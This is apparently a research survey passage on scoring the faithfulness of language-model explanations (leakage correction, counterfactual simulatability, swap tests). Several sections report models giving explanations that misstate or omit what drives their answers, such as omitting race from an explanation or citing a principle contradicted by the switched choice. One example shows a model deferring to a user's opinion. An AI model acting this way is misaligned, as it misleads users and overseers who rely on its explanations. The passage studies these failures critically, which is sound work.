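$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \sum_{e}\Big(\mathcal{L}^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \mathcal{L}^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

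where $\mathcal{L}^e$ is its prediction error on the copy for label $e$. The second term is a penalty. It is large if scaling the evaluator's outputs up or down would reduce the error on one of the copies, which happens when the evaluator trusts a feature that works in some copies and fails in others. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Deleting or masking the leaking words would be simpler, but the rest of the sentence often reveals them. In English, for example, a verb's form can show that the word missing before it must be a negation. In the researchers' pilot experiments, models learned to use such clues. *READER* (2026) presents a system that detects AI-written text and explains its verdicts. Even with the words "AI" and "human" masked in the explanations, a classifier could recover the verdict 99.8% of the time. Some of the remaining text was presumably real evidence,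 such as a description of the writing style, so this result also shows how hard it is to separate leakage from content.

The researchers tested RORA on StrategyQA with four kinds of rationale: a human-written rationale, the same rationale followed by the answer, a vacuous rationale ("Chuck Norris could ride a horse") and the answer alone. A good score should be high for the first two and low for the other two.

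| Score | Human | Human plus answer | Vacuous | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with a larger evaluator (DeBERTa) | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA without leakage removal | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Rationale quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

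Only the two full versions of RORA pass. Without leakage removal, the answer alone scores 0.673. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an uncertainty of 0.693 in natural logarithms, so the bare answer removes nearly all of it. The rationale-quality score has the same flaw, with the bare answer scoring almost three times as high as the human explanation.

REV also scores the bare answer much higher than the human explanation, which gets a slightly negative score. As on e-SNLI, this happens because a vacuous rationale for a yes-or-no question already reveals the answer, so the facts in the human explanation add almost nothing.

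RORA's reported results show that it removes leakage only partly. The bare answer still scores a third as much as the human explanation with the standard evaluator, and about a sixteenth as much with DeBERTa. DeBERTa also gives the human explanations more than three times the score that the standard evaluator does, presumably because it makes better use of the facts. The size of a RORA score therefore means little unless the reader knows which evaluator produced it.

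On ECQA, which has five answer options, both RORA and REV work as intended. RORA scores human explanations at 1.30, human explanations with the answer added at 1.33, and the answer alone at 0.025. The corresponding REV scores are 0.284, 0.271 and −0.010. A question like "What town is known for disco?" has no fixed set of labels, so REV's evaluator can't immediately work out from the vacuous sentence which words to output. LAS again rates the bare answer highest, at 0.506 against 0.365 for the human explanation. RORA scores CoS-E explanations at 0.398, hardly better than vacuous ones at 0.325.

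The method needs careful tuning. With DeBERTa, the vacuous rationales' score falls to about zero only when the threshold for leaking words is lowered from 0.1 to 0.01. A $\lambda$ above 100 pushes all scores toward zero, even those of good explanations. The results were stable over a fairly wide range in between.

A more basic concern is that RORA marks single words by their average effect across a dataset. On e-SNLI, "not" would probably count as leaking, because it is common in explanations of contradictions. But in the explanation of the stick pair, "not empty-handed" is the argument's conclusion, and an evaluator that has learned to disregard "not" can't credit the explanation for that conclusion.

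### How well the scores match human judgment

The researchers had four language models explain the correct answers to 229 StrategyQA questions. Three crowd workers rated each explanation, giving it −1 if it didn't support the answer. Otherwise, they scored how much information it added to the question and answer, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough).

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
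| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RORA without leakage removal | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| Rationale quality | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RORA, RORA without leakage removal and the rationale-quality score all rank the models in the same order as people do, so correcting for leakage isn't necessary to get this order right. REV ranks the worst model first.

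The correction narrows GPT-4's lead over people. It lowers GPT-4's score by 44%, from 0.501 to 0.283, but the score of the human explanations by only 5%, from 0.121 to 0.115, apparently because GPT-4's explanations leak the answer much more. GPT-4's explanations still score more than twice as high as the human ones, perhaps because StrategyQA's human explanations are lists of facts that leave the reader to draw the conclusion.

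For individual explanations, RORA has a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is modest, accounting for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. If the calculation pooled all four models, part of the correlation would come from the large differences between models, and RORA would be even less useful for choosing between two explanations by the same model. REV is also a weak baseline, because it hardly works on yes-or-no questions. The published item-level comparison leaves out the rationale-quality score, which would have been a stronger one.

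### Keeping the explanation away from the predictor

Pruthi and colleagues give their student models explanations only during training. The models then make predictions without the explanations, so leakage can't inflate the score.

The researchers tried two ways of training the student. One trains its attention on the highlighted words, and the other teaches it to mark those words itself as well as predict the output. To check that good explanations help, the researchers first used human highlights in film reviews. With 600 reviews, attention training raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews the gain was smaller, from 81.1% to 84.0%. Accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the human highlights (a correlation of −0.72 with the amount removed).

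Pruthi and colleagues report that highlights which merely encode the output never beat training without explanations, but their results contain an exception. When trained on 4,000 reviews with these highlights, a simple network without attention matched the task model on 77.4% of new reviews, compared with 71.1% when trained without highlights. Random highlights gave 75.8%, so most of the gain probably came from learning a second task rather than from what the highlights contained. A fair test should therefore compare explanations with random ones as well as with none.

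The method can also disagree sharply with deletion tests. LIME scored best on ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures, but a BERT student that learned from LIME's highlights through attention training did no better than one without explanations (91.3% against 91.5% with 1,000 reviews). The researchers point out that LIME learns from inputs with words removed, similar to those in the deletion tests. Rankings from different students agreed moderately on average, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

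The benefit of an explanation also depends on how much the student can learn without it. On question answering, explanations from the task model raised a student's F1 by 7.9 points with 250 training examples, by 2.9 with 4,000, and not at all with 16,000. The score measures how much faster a student learns with explanations, so a score of zero may only mean that the student had plenty of examples.

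Sia and colleagues remove the reader altogether. They turn the explanation's claim into a new question and put it to the task model. For example, a hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl", the label is entailment and the explanation is "The dog is an animal." If the model really relies on this fact, it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl." For a contradiction, the explanation typically states that one thing is not another, and swapping them should turn the contradiction into an entailment. A neutral pair produces two new hypotheses, one expected to be entailed and one neutral. A language model finds the two terms and rewrites the hypothesis after seeing a few examples. The score is

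$$\text{FTC} = 1 - d\big(p(\hat{y}^{\text{cf}}),\, p(y^{\text{cf}})\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the task model's prediction for the new hypothesis and the label that follows logically from the explanation. FTC stands for "faithfulness through counterfactuals". This approach needs no evaluator trained on explanations, and it tests the task model itself, which neither REV nor RORA does.

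In the test that LAS had failed, explanations written from the image, the sentence and the label had an FTC score of 0.126, and those written from the label alone scored −0.245. Sia and colleagues also checked whether scores were higher when people and the task model gave the same label to a new hypothesis written by a person. Depending on the label, a randomly chosen case of agreement had a higher FTC score than a randomly chosen case of disagreement 63% to 75% of the time. For LAS, the range was 41% to 59%, where 50% is chance. The researchers expected FTC to do better because its procedure is so similar to the test. They had also excluded cases in which people's labels conflicted with the logic of the explanation, and the results were negative when those cases were included.

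The logic fails when an explanation gives only part of the reason. With the crowd worker's explanation of the stick pair, swapping "empty-handed" for "holding a stick" gives "An adult is walking away, holding a stick", which the method treats as an entailment. But the premise never mentions that the adult is walking away, so a good model should answer "neutral", and the method would then count a sensible explanation as unfaithful. Sia and colleagues state that they assume the relation in the explanation is enough to explain the label. Their method also works only for natural language inference, since most other explanations are too complicated to convert into a swap of two terms.

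### Newer scores and old problems

Some recent scores use the drop in uncertainty without correcting for leakage. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, measures how much a rationale raises the log probability of the correct answer under an existing 72-billion-parameter model. This avoids training an evaluator, but a rationale that states the answer would score very well. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a related measure and reports that it correlates strongly with whether a predictor picks the answer that the rationale supports, so the measure may add little to simply checking which answer the predictor picks.

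Length could be another confounder. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between the V-information of rationales and their average length across seven datasets. However, five of the seven V-information values lie within 0.005 of zero. The correlation depends almost entirely on the other two, which are −0.222 and 0.178, so it is weak evidence that longer rationales get higher scores.

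Correcting for leakage also requires detecting it, which is still unreliable. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), 41 people judged 1,149 hints. A check for the exact answer was usually right when it reported a leak (a precision of 0.834) but found only 7.5% of the leaks that people noticed. A language model made the opposite error when it decided that a hint about the main component of bauxite gave away the answer "aluminum", although the participant hadn't reported a leak. Whether this hint leaks the answer depends on whether the reader knows what bauxite is.

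In mathematics, a reader may be able to recover the answer from the working even when it isn't stated. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested how often a model could extract the answer from a chain of thought for competition problems. Masking the stated answer lowered the model's success rate from 91.3% to 73.3%, and masking every digit lowered it to zero. Most chains of thought therefore still reveal the answer after the stated answer is removed, which may be appropriate because a good derivation should let the reader work out the result.

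Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, look for repetition within the reasoning. They divide what a step and the earlier steps reveal about the answer into parts: information that only one of them provides (unique), information that both provide (redundant), and information that emerges only from the two together (synergistic). For example, if one step computes $3x$, the next computes $2y$ and the answer is $3x + 2y$, neither step determines the answer alone, so the information is largely synergistic. Their index for step $S_i$, with $S_{<i}$ for the earlier steps and $A$ for the answer, is

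$$\text{RRI}_i = \text{Red}(A : S_i, S_{<i}) - \eta \cdot \max\{\text{Uni}(A : S_i \mid S_{<i}),\ \text{Syn}(A : S_i, S_{<i})\}$$

with $\eta \geq 1$. A high value means that the step mostly repeats what came before. On a dataset with labeled redundant steps, the index identified them over 10 points more accurately than methods based on similarity or on total information gain. Halder and colleagues also report that a version for whole chains of thought correlates strongly with their length (0.73 to 0.95 for three models on school math problems). But this version counts repetitive steps, and longer texts have more steps to count.

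The index solves a different problem from REV and RORA. It penalizes a model only for repeating the answer. A step that states the answer for the first time without any reasoning still counts as a valuable contribution, because its information is unique.

### Support without truth

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. They tested it on sentences from a knowledge base that contain the right answer but don't explain it. These averaged 0.26, and human explanations of the same questions averaged 1.14, so REV usually distinguishes the two. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, the absurd sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost the same as the human explanation (0.48).

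In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the input until T5 answered the housework question with "backache". The model explained that backache is being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. This explanation is false and has nothing to do with housework, but it scored 1.33. RORA has the same limitation, which can't be detected from its human ratings because raters were told to ignore factual errors.

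The evaluators also pick up faults from their training data. REV's evaluators learn from human explanations, so they need a dataset of good explanations. REV ranked the sources of ECQA explanations in the same order with four different evaluator models, but the scores differed.

REV and RORA also do not test whether the task model used the reasons in its explanation. The hypothetical bank's explanation about income would probably score well on both, and it would get the same scores if a person had written it.

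Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish three properties of a chain of thought. The text is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds nothing further about the answer, and necessary if changing the text would change the answer. REV and RORA measure something close to sufficiency, which Jia and colleagues stress doesn't show that the model relied on the text. To test necessity, researchers have to intervene on the model, for instance by blocking its access to its own reasoning.

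They compared two models on questions where a misleading hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Qwen3-8B correctly scored higher on measures of sufficiency and of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the text, but it scored lower on a necessity measure based on blocking access to the text. With only two models, even a random measure would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

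A text could meet all three conditions and still be useless as an explanation. If a model's entire chain of thought is "The answer is True" and it then copies this answer, the text is sufficient and complete, and changing it would probably change the output. The text would be faithful in this limited sense, but an observer would learn nothing from it about how the model will answer the next question.

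## Language models that predict answers to changed questions

When a simulator has to predict the model's answer to a changed question, it can't just copy the original answer from the explanation. In most studies of this kind, the simulator is given the original answer whether or not it is also given the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats the answer gives it no new information.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives an example of a changed question. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon. A reader who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too. When the researchers asked, GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, but it leads readers to the wrong prediction.

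### Precision and generality

This 2023 study introduced the test for free-text explanations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions and explained their answers, either before or after giving them. The evaluation then had three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each explanation and wrote new questions whose answers it might help a reader predict. For yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, they wrote ten per explanation.
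2. Annotators decided whether the original question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to each new question. The researchers discarded the questions for which they implied none, about 41% on StrategyQA.
3. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and compared its answers with those the annotators had inferred.

Let $C^*$ be the set of remaining questions for one explanation, $h(x')$ the answer the annotators inferred for question $x'$, $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer, and $\alpha$ a measure of how similar two questions are. The two scores are

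$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o_{x'}\big], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \operatorname*{average}_{x' \neq x''}\ \alpha(x', x'')$$

Precision is the share of the remaining questions for which annotators correctly inferred the model's answer, so five out of six gives 0.83. Generality is high when the explanation applies to very different questions. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork". Precision and generality were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05.

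Annotators can find it hard to agree on what an explanation implies. For example, one explanation was that monkeys don't outlive people because monkeys live about 20 years and people about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer from this how the model would decide whether turtles outlive sharks, while others pointed out that it gives neither animal's lifespan. The researchers therefore told annotators to judge strictly what follows from the explanation and to use common sense only to fill gaps. Even so, the annotators agreed only moderately on StrategyQA, with a kappa of 0.50. GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49).

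On a second task, predicting which of two replies to an online post people prefer, the annotators' agreement with each other was a kappa of 0.27. GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.30, so the researchers used it as the simulator for that task. Because the annotators hardly agreed with each other, this match is weak evidence that GPT-4 is a good simulator.

The table shows precision in percent.

| | GPT-3.5, explains first | GPT-3.5, explains afterwards | GPT-4, explains first | GPT-4, explains afterwards |
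|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferred replies | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, and explaining before answering had no clear advantage. To check that bad explanations score lower, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. On StrategyQA, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because an argument for the wrong answer leads readers to expect wrong answers to related questions.

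The study didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations, so the explanations could have contributed a lot or hardly anything to the 84% precision.

The study also had annotators rate the plausibility of four explanations of the same input. The rank correlation between these ratings and precision averaged 0.02. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with each other, so noise in the ratings alone doesn't explain the result. But each precision score is based on only about five or six questions, and chance differences in precision would also push the correlation toward zero. The finding agrees with Hase and Bansal's student experiment. If it is right, training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

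### Questions that test something else

A simulator can make a wrong prediction even when the explanation is sound. Mayne and colleagues take an example from the 2023 study in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one gram. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The model's answer depends on the weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. If the model wrongly puts that weight at three grams, it will answer no, and the explanation will lose a point if the simulator predicted yes.

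They solve this by taking the changed inputs from tables of data, such as medical records. They convert ages and other numbers to ranges and use a template to turn each row into a short description of a patient, an employee or a bank customer. The model might predict whether a patient has heart disease. The researchers then look for rows that differ from that patient's in at most two features, and the simulator predicts the model's answer for one of them. The new description contains all the facts about the patient, so the simulator mainly has to work out how the model weighs them.

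Using existing rows also avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. However, only five of their seven datasets contain records of real people. The employee records are synthetic, and the researchers wrote a program to generate *Moral Machines*, a set of choices about whom a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail.

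### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible, because a simulator that already predicts well has less room to improve:

$$\text{normalized simulatability gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. In other words, the explanations removed 30% of the simulator's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is also 9 points, but it removes 90% of the errors. The score is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they make no difference overall, and negative if they do more harm than good.

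The normalized score still depends on the simulator. Averaged over the models in the study, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9% and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. The normalized gains are 34% and 23%.

### Eighteen models and five simulators

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of original and changed inputs from each dataset. Every question had two possible answers. Qwen3-32B, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b served as simulators, and the table shows averages over all five.

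| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Raw gain, points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

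Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions of their answers to changed questions. The raw gains ranged from 3.8 points for Qwen 3 0.6B to 10.8 points for Gemma 3 4B, or from 11.0% to 36.5% when normalized. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models explained themselves better. But Gemma 3 4B has four billion parameters, so size seems to matter only up to a modest level of ability.

The models also stated how confident they were in each answer. Explanations of high-confidence answers raised simulators' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence answers, although the high-confidence answers were not correct more often.

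Results varied much more between datasets than between most of the models. The average normalized gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving-car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so simulators would have done considerably better without its explanations. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers switched the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle can't have been its whole reason, and a reader who relied on that explanation would have predicted the wrong answer to the switched dilemma.

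Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The name is somewhat too strong, because the definition doesn't require that any simulator was right before reading the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict with or without it.

In the breast cancer data, such failures were 1.83 times as common when the changed input altered whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the income data, they were no more common when race, sex or age changed, so the results showed no general sign that explanations omit these features when models use them. Individual explanations can still do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of one explanation even though its prediction changed when those features changed.

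The gain also depends on how different the changed input is. For Qwen 3 32B, it fell steadily as the researchers allowed more features to change. They also tested written questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to make the changes. The normalized gains on these questions were 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below the same models' averages on the main datasets.

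### Whether the explanation has to be the model's own

Some of the gain may come from correcting a bias in the simulators, which predicted too often that the model would change its answer when they had no explanation. When the model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Any convincing argument for the original answer might have this effect, even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached that answer.

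Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They left out simulators related to whichever model had written the explanation. The table shows normalized gains for the three strongest models in each family. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference, points |
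|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude mentioned her low pay, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed when the question was changed to give her more education and a longer time at the company. All five simulators predicted a model's new answer correctly from that model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

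Such cases are rare enough that an explanation borrowed from another model still produced between 88% and 95% of the normalized gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from information that another model could supply without access to how the first one decided. This weakens the study's case for faithfulness but doesn't refute it, because models from different families may weigh chest pain or salary similarly, and a borrowed explanation would then often be accurate by coincidence.

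The researchers attribute the remaining difference to "privileged access", meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider can't learn from its answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for this access in another way and did not find it. They recorded how edits to a prompt changed Qwen3-8B's behavior, then trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on these records to predict the effect of new edits. If Qwen had privileged access, it should have predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, but the two did equally well. They also did equally well when trained to predict Llama's behavior.

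The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since one tested explanations from models without further training and the other tested yes-or-no predictions after training. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that their models may have needed more training data to show such an advantage.

### Models that don't always give the same answer

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this undermines tests that change the input and check whether the output changes, because the output might have changed anyway. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also affect the answer, as can asking for an explanation. Artificial inputs may contain patterns that models exploit. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore ask researchers not to treat a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

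This objection applies to Mayne and colleagues' main experiment, which used one answer per input. To measure how much the inconsistency matters, they also had two models answer every changed question many times and calculated how well a perfect simulator would do if it always predicted the model's most common answer. If a model answers yes in nine runs out of ten, even this simulator will be wrong one time in ten.

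For Qwen 3 32B, the perfect simulator's normalized gain was 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the real simulators. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. The perfect simulator's gains imply that Qwen gave its most common answer about 94% of the time and Gemma about 97%. The models' inconsistency therefore explains some, but well under half, of the gap between the real simulators' gains and 100%.

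Random variation in the model's answers also can't produce a positive average gain by itself, because it affects predictions made both with and without the explanation. It is a more serious problem when judging individual explanations. Some may have been rated "highly misleading" because all five simulators predicted the model's usual answer and the model happened to give the other one.

In one of the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but no simulator could have used it to predict the next choice.

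The evidence on sensitivity to wording is more limited. Mayne and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B three versions of their prompts, each assigning it a different role, such as diagnosis assistant, physician or cardiologist. The normalized gains were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, which are within each other's margins of error.

Karvonen and colleagues deal with inconsistency more directly by comparing how often a behavior occurs before and after an edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They count an edit as changing the behavior only if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged only if the rate moves by 15 or less. This method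 removes most of the doubt about whether a difference is due to chance, but it requires many more responses and excludes moderate effects.

### Summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit and colleagues adapted precision and generality to explanations of longer outputs, specifically news summaries and medical advice. A changed input is usable if it contains everything the explanation mentions as important. Precision is the share of expected points that appear in the model's new output. If an explanation leads readers to expect four points in a summary and three appear, precision is 0.75.

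The medical explanations were less precise than the news ones and applied to fewer cases. Among the new inputs that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, 74 of 76 news articles were usable, compared with 52 of 90 medical questions. Generality was about 0.5 for news and 0.20 to 0.26 for medicine.

The researchers suggest that models explain skills better than they explain the use of knowledge. Summarizing any article involves much the same steps, while a small detail can change medical advice completely. For example, a model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up longer, but if the person mentions taking a caffeine supplement, it might advise them to stop taking it.

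The instructions probably explain part of the difference in generality. The news prompt warned the model that it would be heavily penalized for overly specific explanations, while the medical prompt asked it to identify the important details of the patient's question.

In a larger evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo replaced the annotators. The table shows precision.

| Model | News, explains first | News, explains afterwards | Medicine, explains first | Medicine, explains afterwards |
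|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Medical explanations were again less precise, or at best equally precise. For news, all three models did better when they explained first, but in the smaller human evaluation GPT-4 Turbo did better when it explained afterwards, so the study doesn't show which order is better for summaries.

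### Important sentences or written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations based on feature attribution, which measures how much each part of the input affects the output. The attribution method changed parts of a Wikipedia passage to find which ones most affected a model's answer to a question about the passage. A template then turned these findings into a sentence stating which parts the model mainly relied on.

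The simulator, GPT-5 mini, predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
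| Most important sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most important words, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

A stilted template that quoted one sentence from the passage was far more useful than the explanations the models gave after answering, while isolated words were no use. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when GPT-4o mini rewrote the attribution as fluent prose, perhaps because the rewrite lost some of the passage's wording.

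Leakage can return when the original and changed questions concern the same passage, because the model's reasoning about the first may practically contain the answer to the second. In one case, the changed question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the simulator guessed 1890. The model's reasoning about the original question happened to state that the passage does not mention this office, and with that reasoning the simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Llama's reasoning also improved the simulator's predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself, so most of the benefit was not specific to the model, as in the swap test.

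This may also explain why Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user helped simulators more than their chains of thought did. Reasoning about one patient is unlikely to contain facts about another. The chains of thought were also more than five times as long as the explanations, at 722 words on average, so simulators may have had more trouble finding the useful parts.

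### Training models to write explanations that simulators can use

Hase and Potts used a simulator's predictions to train models and got a large improvement only for planted cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion.

Before training, the simulator could identify 12% of cue-influenced answers on SNLI sentence pairs from the reasoning. Training raised this to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b argued that eating it was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it still deferred to the user, but it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and normally deserved a yes, then stated that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

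For more varied changes, such as asking the same question about different things, the researchers kept only questions that the simulator and the model answered differently, so the simulator couldn't predict the model's answer just by giving its own. The researchers also measured how well the simulator did when it was given the model's original answer but not its reasoning.

This comparison shows that part of the small improvement did not come from the explanations. The advantage from seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3.0 on questions about justice. But on everyday moral questions and legal questions, simulators improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, with or without the reasoning. Training brought no improvement on a general-knowledge test. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted cues and the more varied changes.

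*Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes to score explanations for training by how well an outside simulator can use them. Its example of an easily tested explanation is a model's statement that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but a user who read an accurate statement of it would know exactly which harmless requests the model will refuse.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to train models to give more general explanations, using ordinary chatbot conversations. An AI agent looked for unexpected behavior, such as Gemma's error about the range of the function, and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. Two Qwen models then learned to write similar reports about their own behavior. On new cases, these explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about the effects of edits were often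 wrong.

The same models did better when trained only to say whether a particular edit would change their behavior. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the task and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit.

The researchers also gave Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activations, but none improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, the descriptions stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

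## Do automated simulators use the explanation, and do they stand in for people?

Researchers who replace people with a model simulator assume that the simulator bases its predictions at least partly on the explanation, and that an explanation that helps the simulator would also help a person. Several studies have tested these assumptions, and neither holds reliably.

### Three requirements for a score

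In FRAME, Chan and colleagues proposed requirements for any score of rationale-label consistency, meaning how well an explanation fits the label that the task model predicted. Simulatability gain is the usual score of this kind. Their tests use an artificial explanation that consists of the predicted label and nothing else, such as "contradiction" for the stick pair. Nothing could fit the label better, so they require that

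1. the bare label scores higher than any other explanation,
2. its score stays the same when researchers reword it and changes when they alter its meaning, and
3. its score is about the same however accurate the task model is.

To test the third requirement, the researchers deliberately weakened some task models by training them on fewer examples or on wrong labels, or by using a smaller version of T5. They also compared items a task model got right with those it got wrong.

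They tested four scores. The first uses the task model as its own simulator. The second and third use a pair of pretrained T5 simulators, one given the explanation and one without it. The second score trains the pair to predict the correct labels, as in Wiegreffe and colleagues' rationale-quality score, while the third trains them to predict the task model's outputs, much as Hase and colleagues do with their simulator. The fourth score, which Chan and colleagues propose, also trains the pair on the task model's outputs but starts from random weights, so the simulators have no knowledge from earlier training. The table gives results in percentage points.

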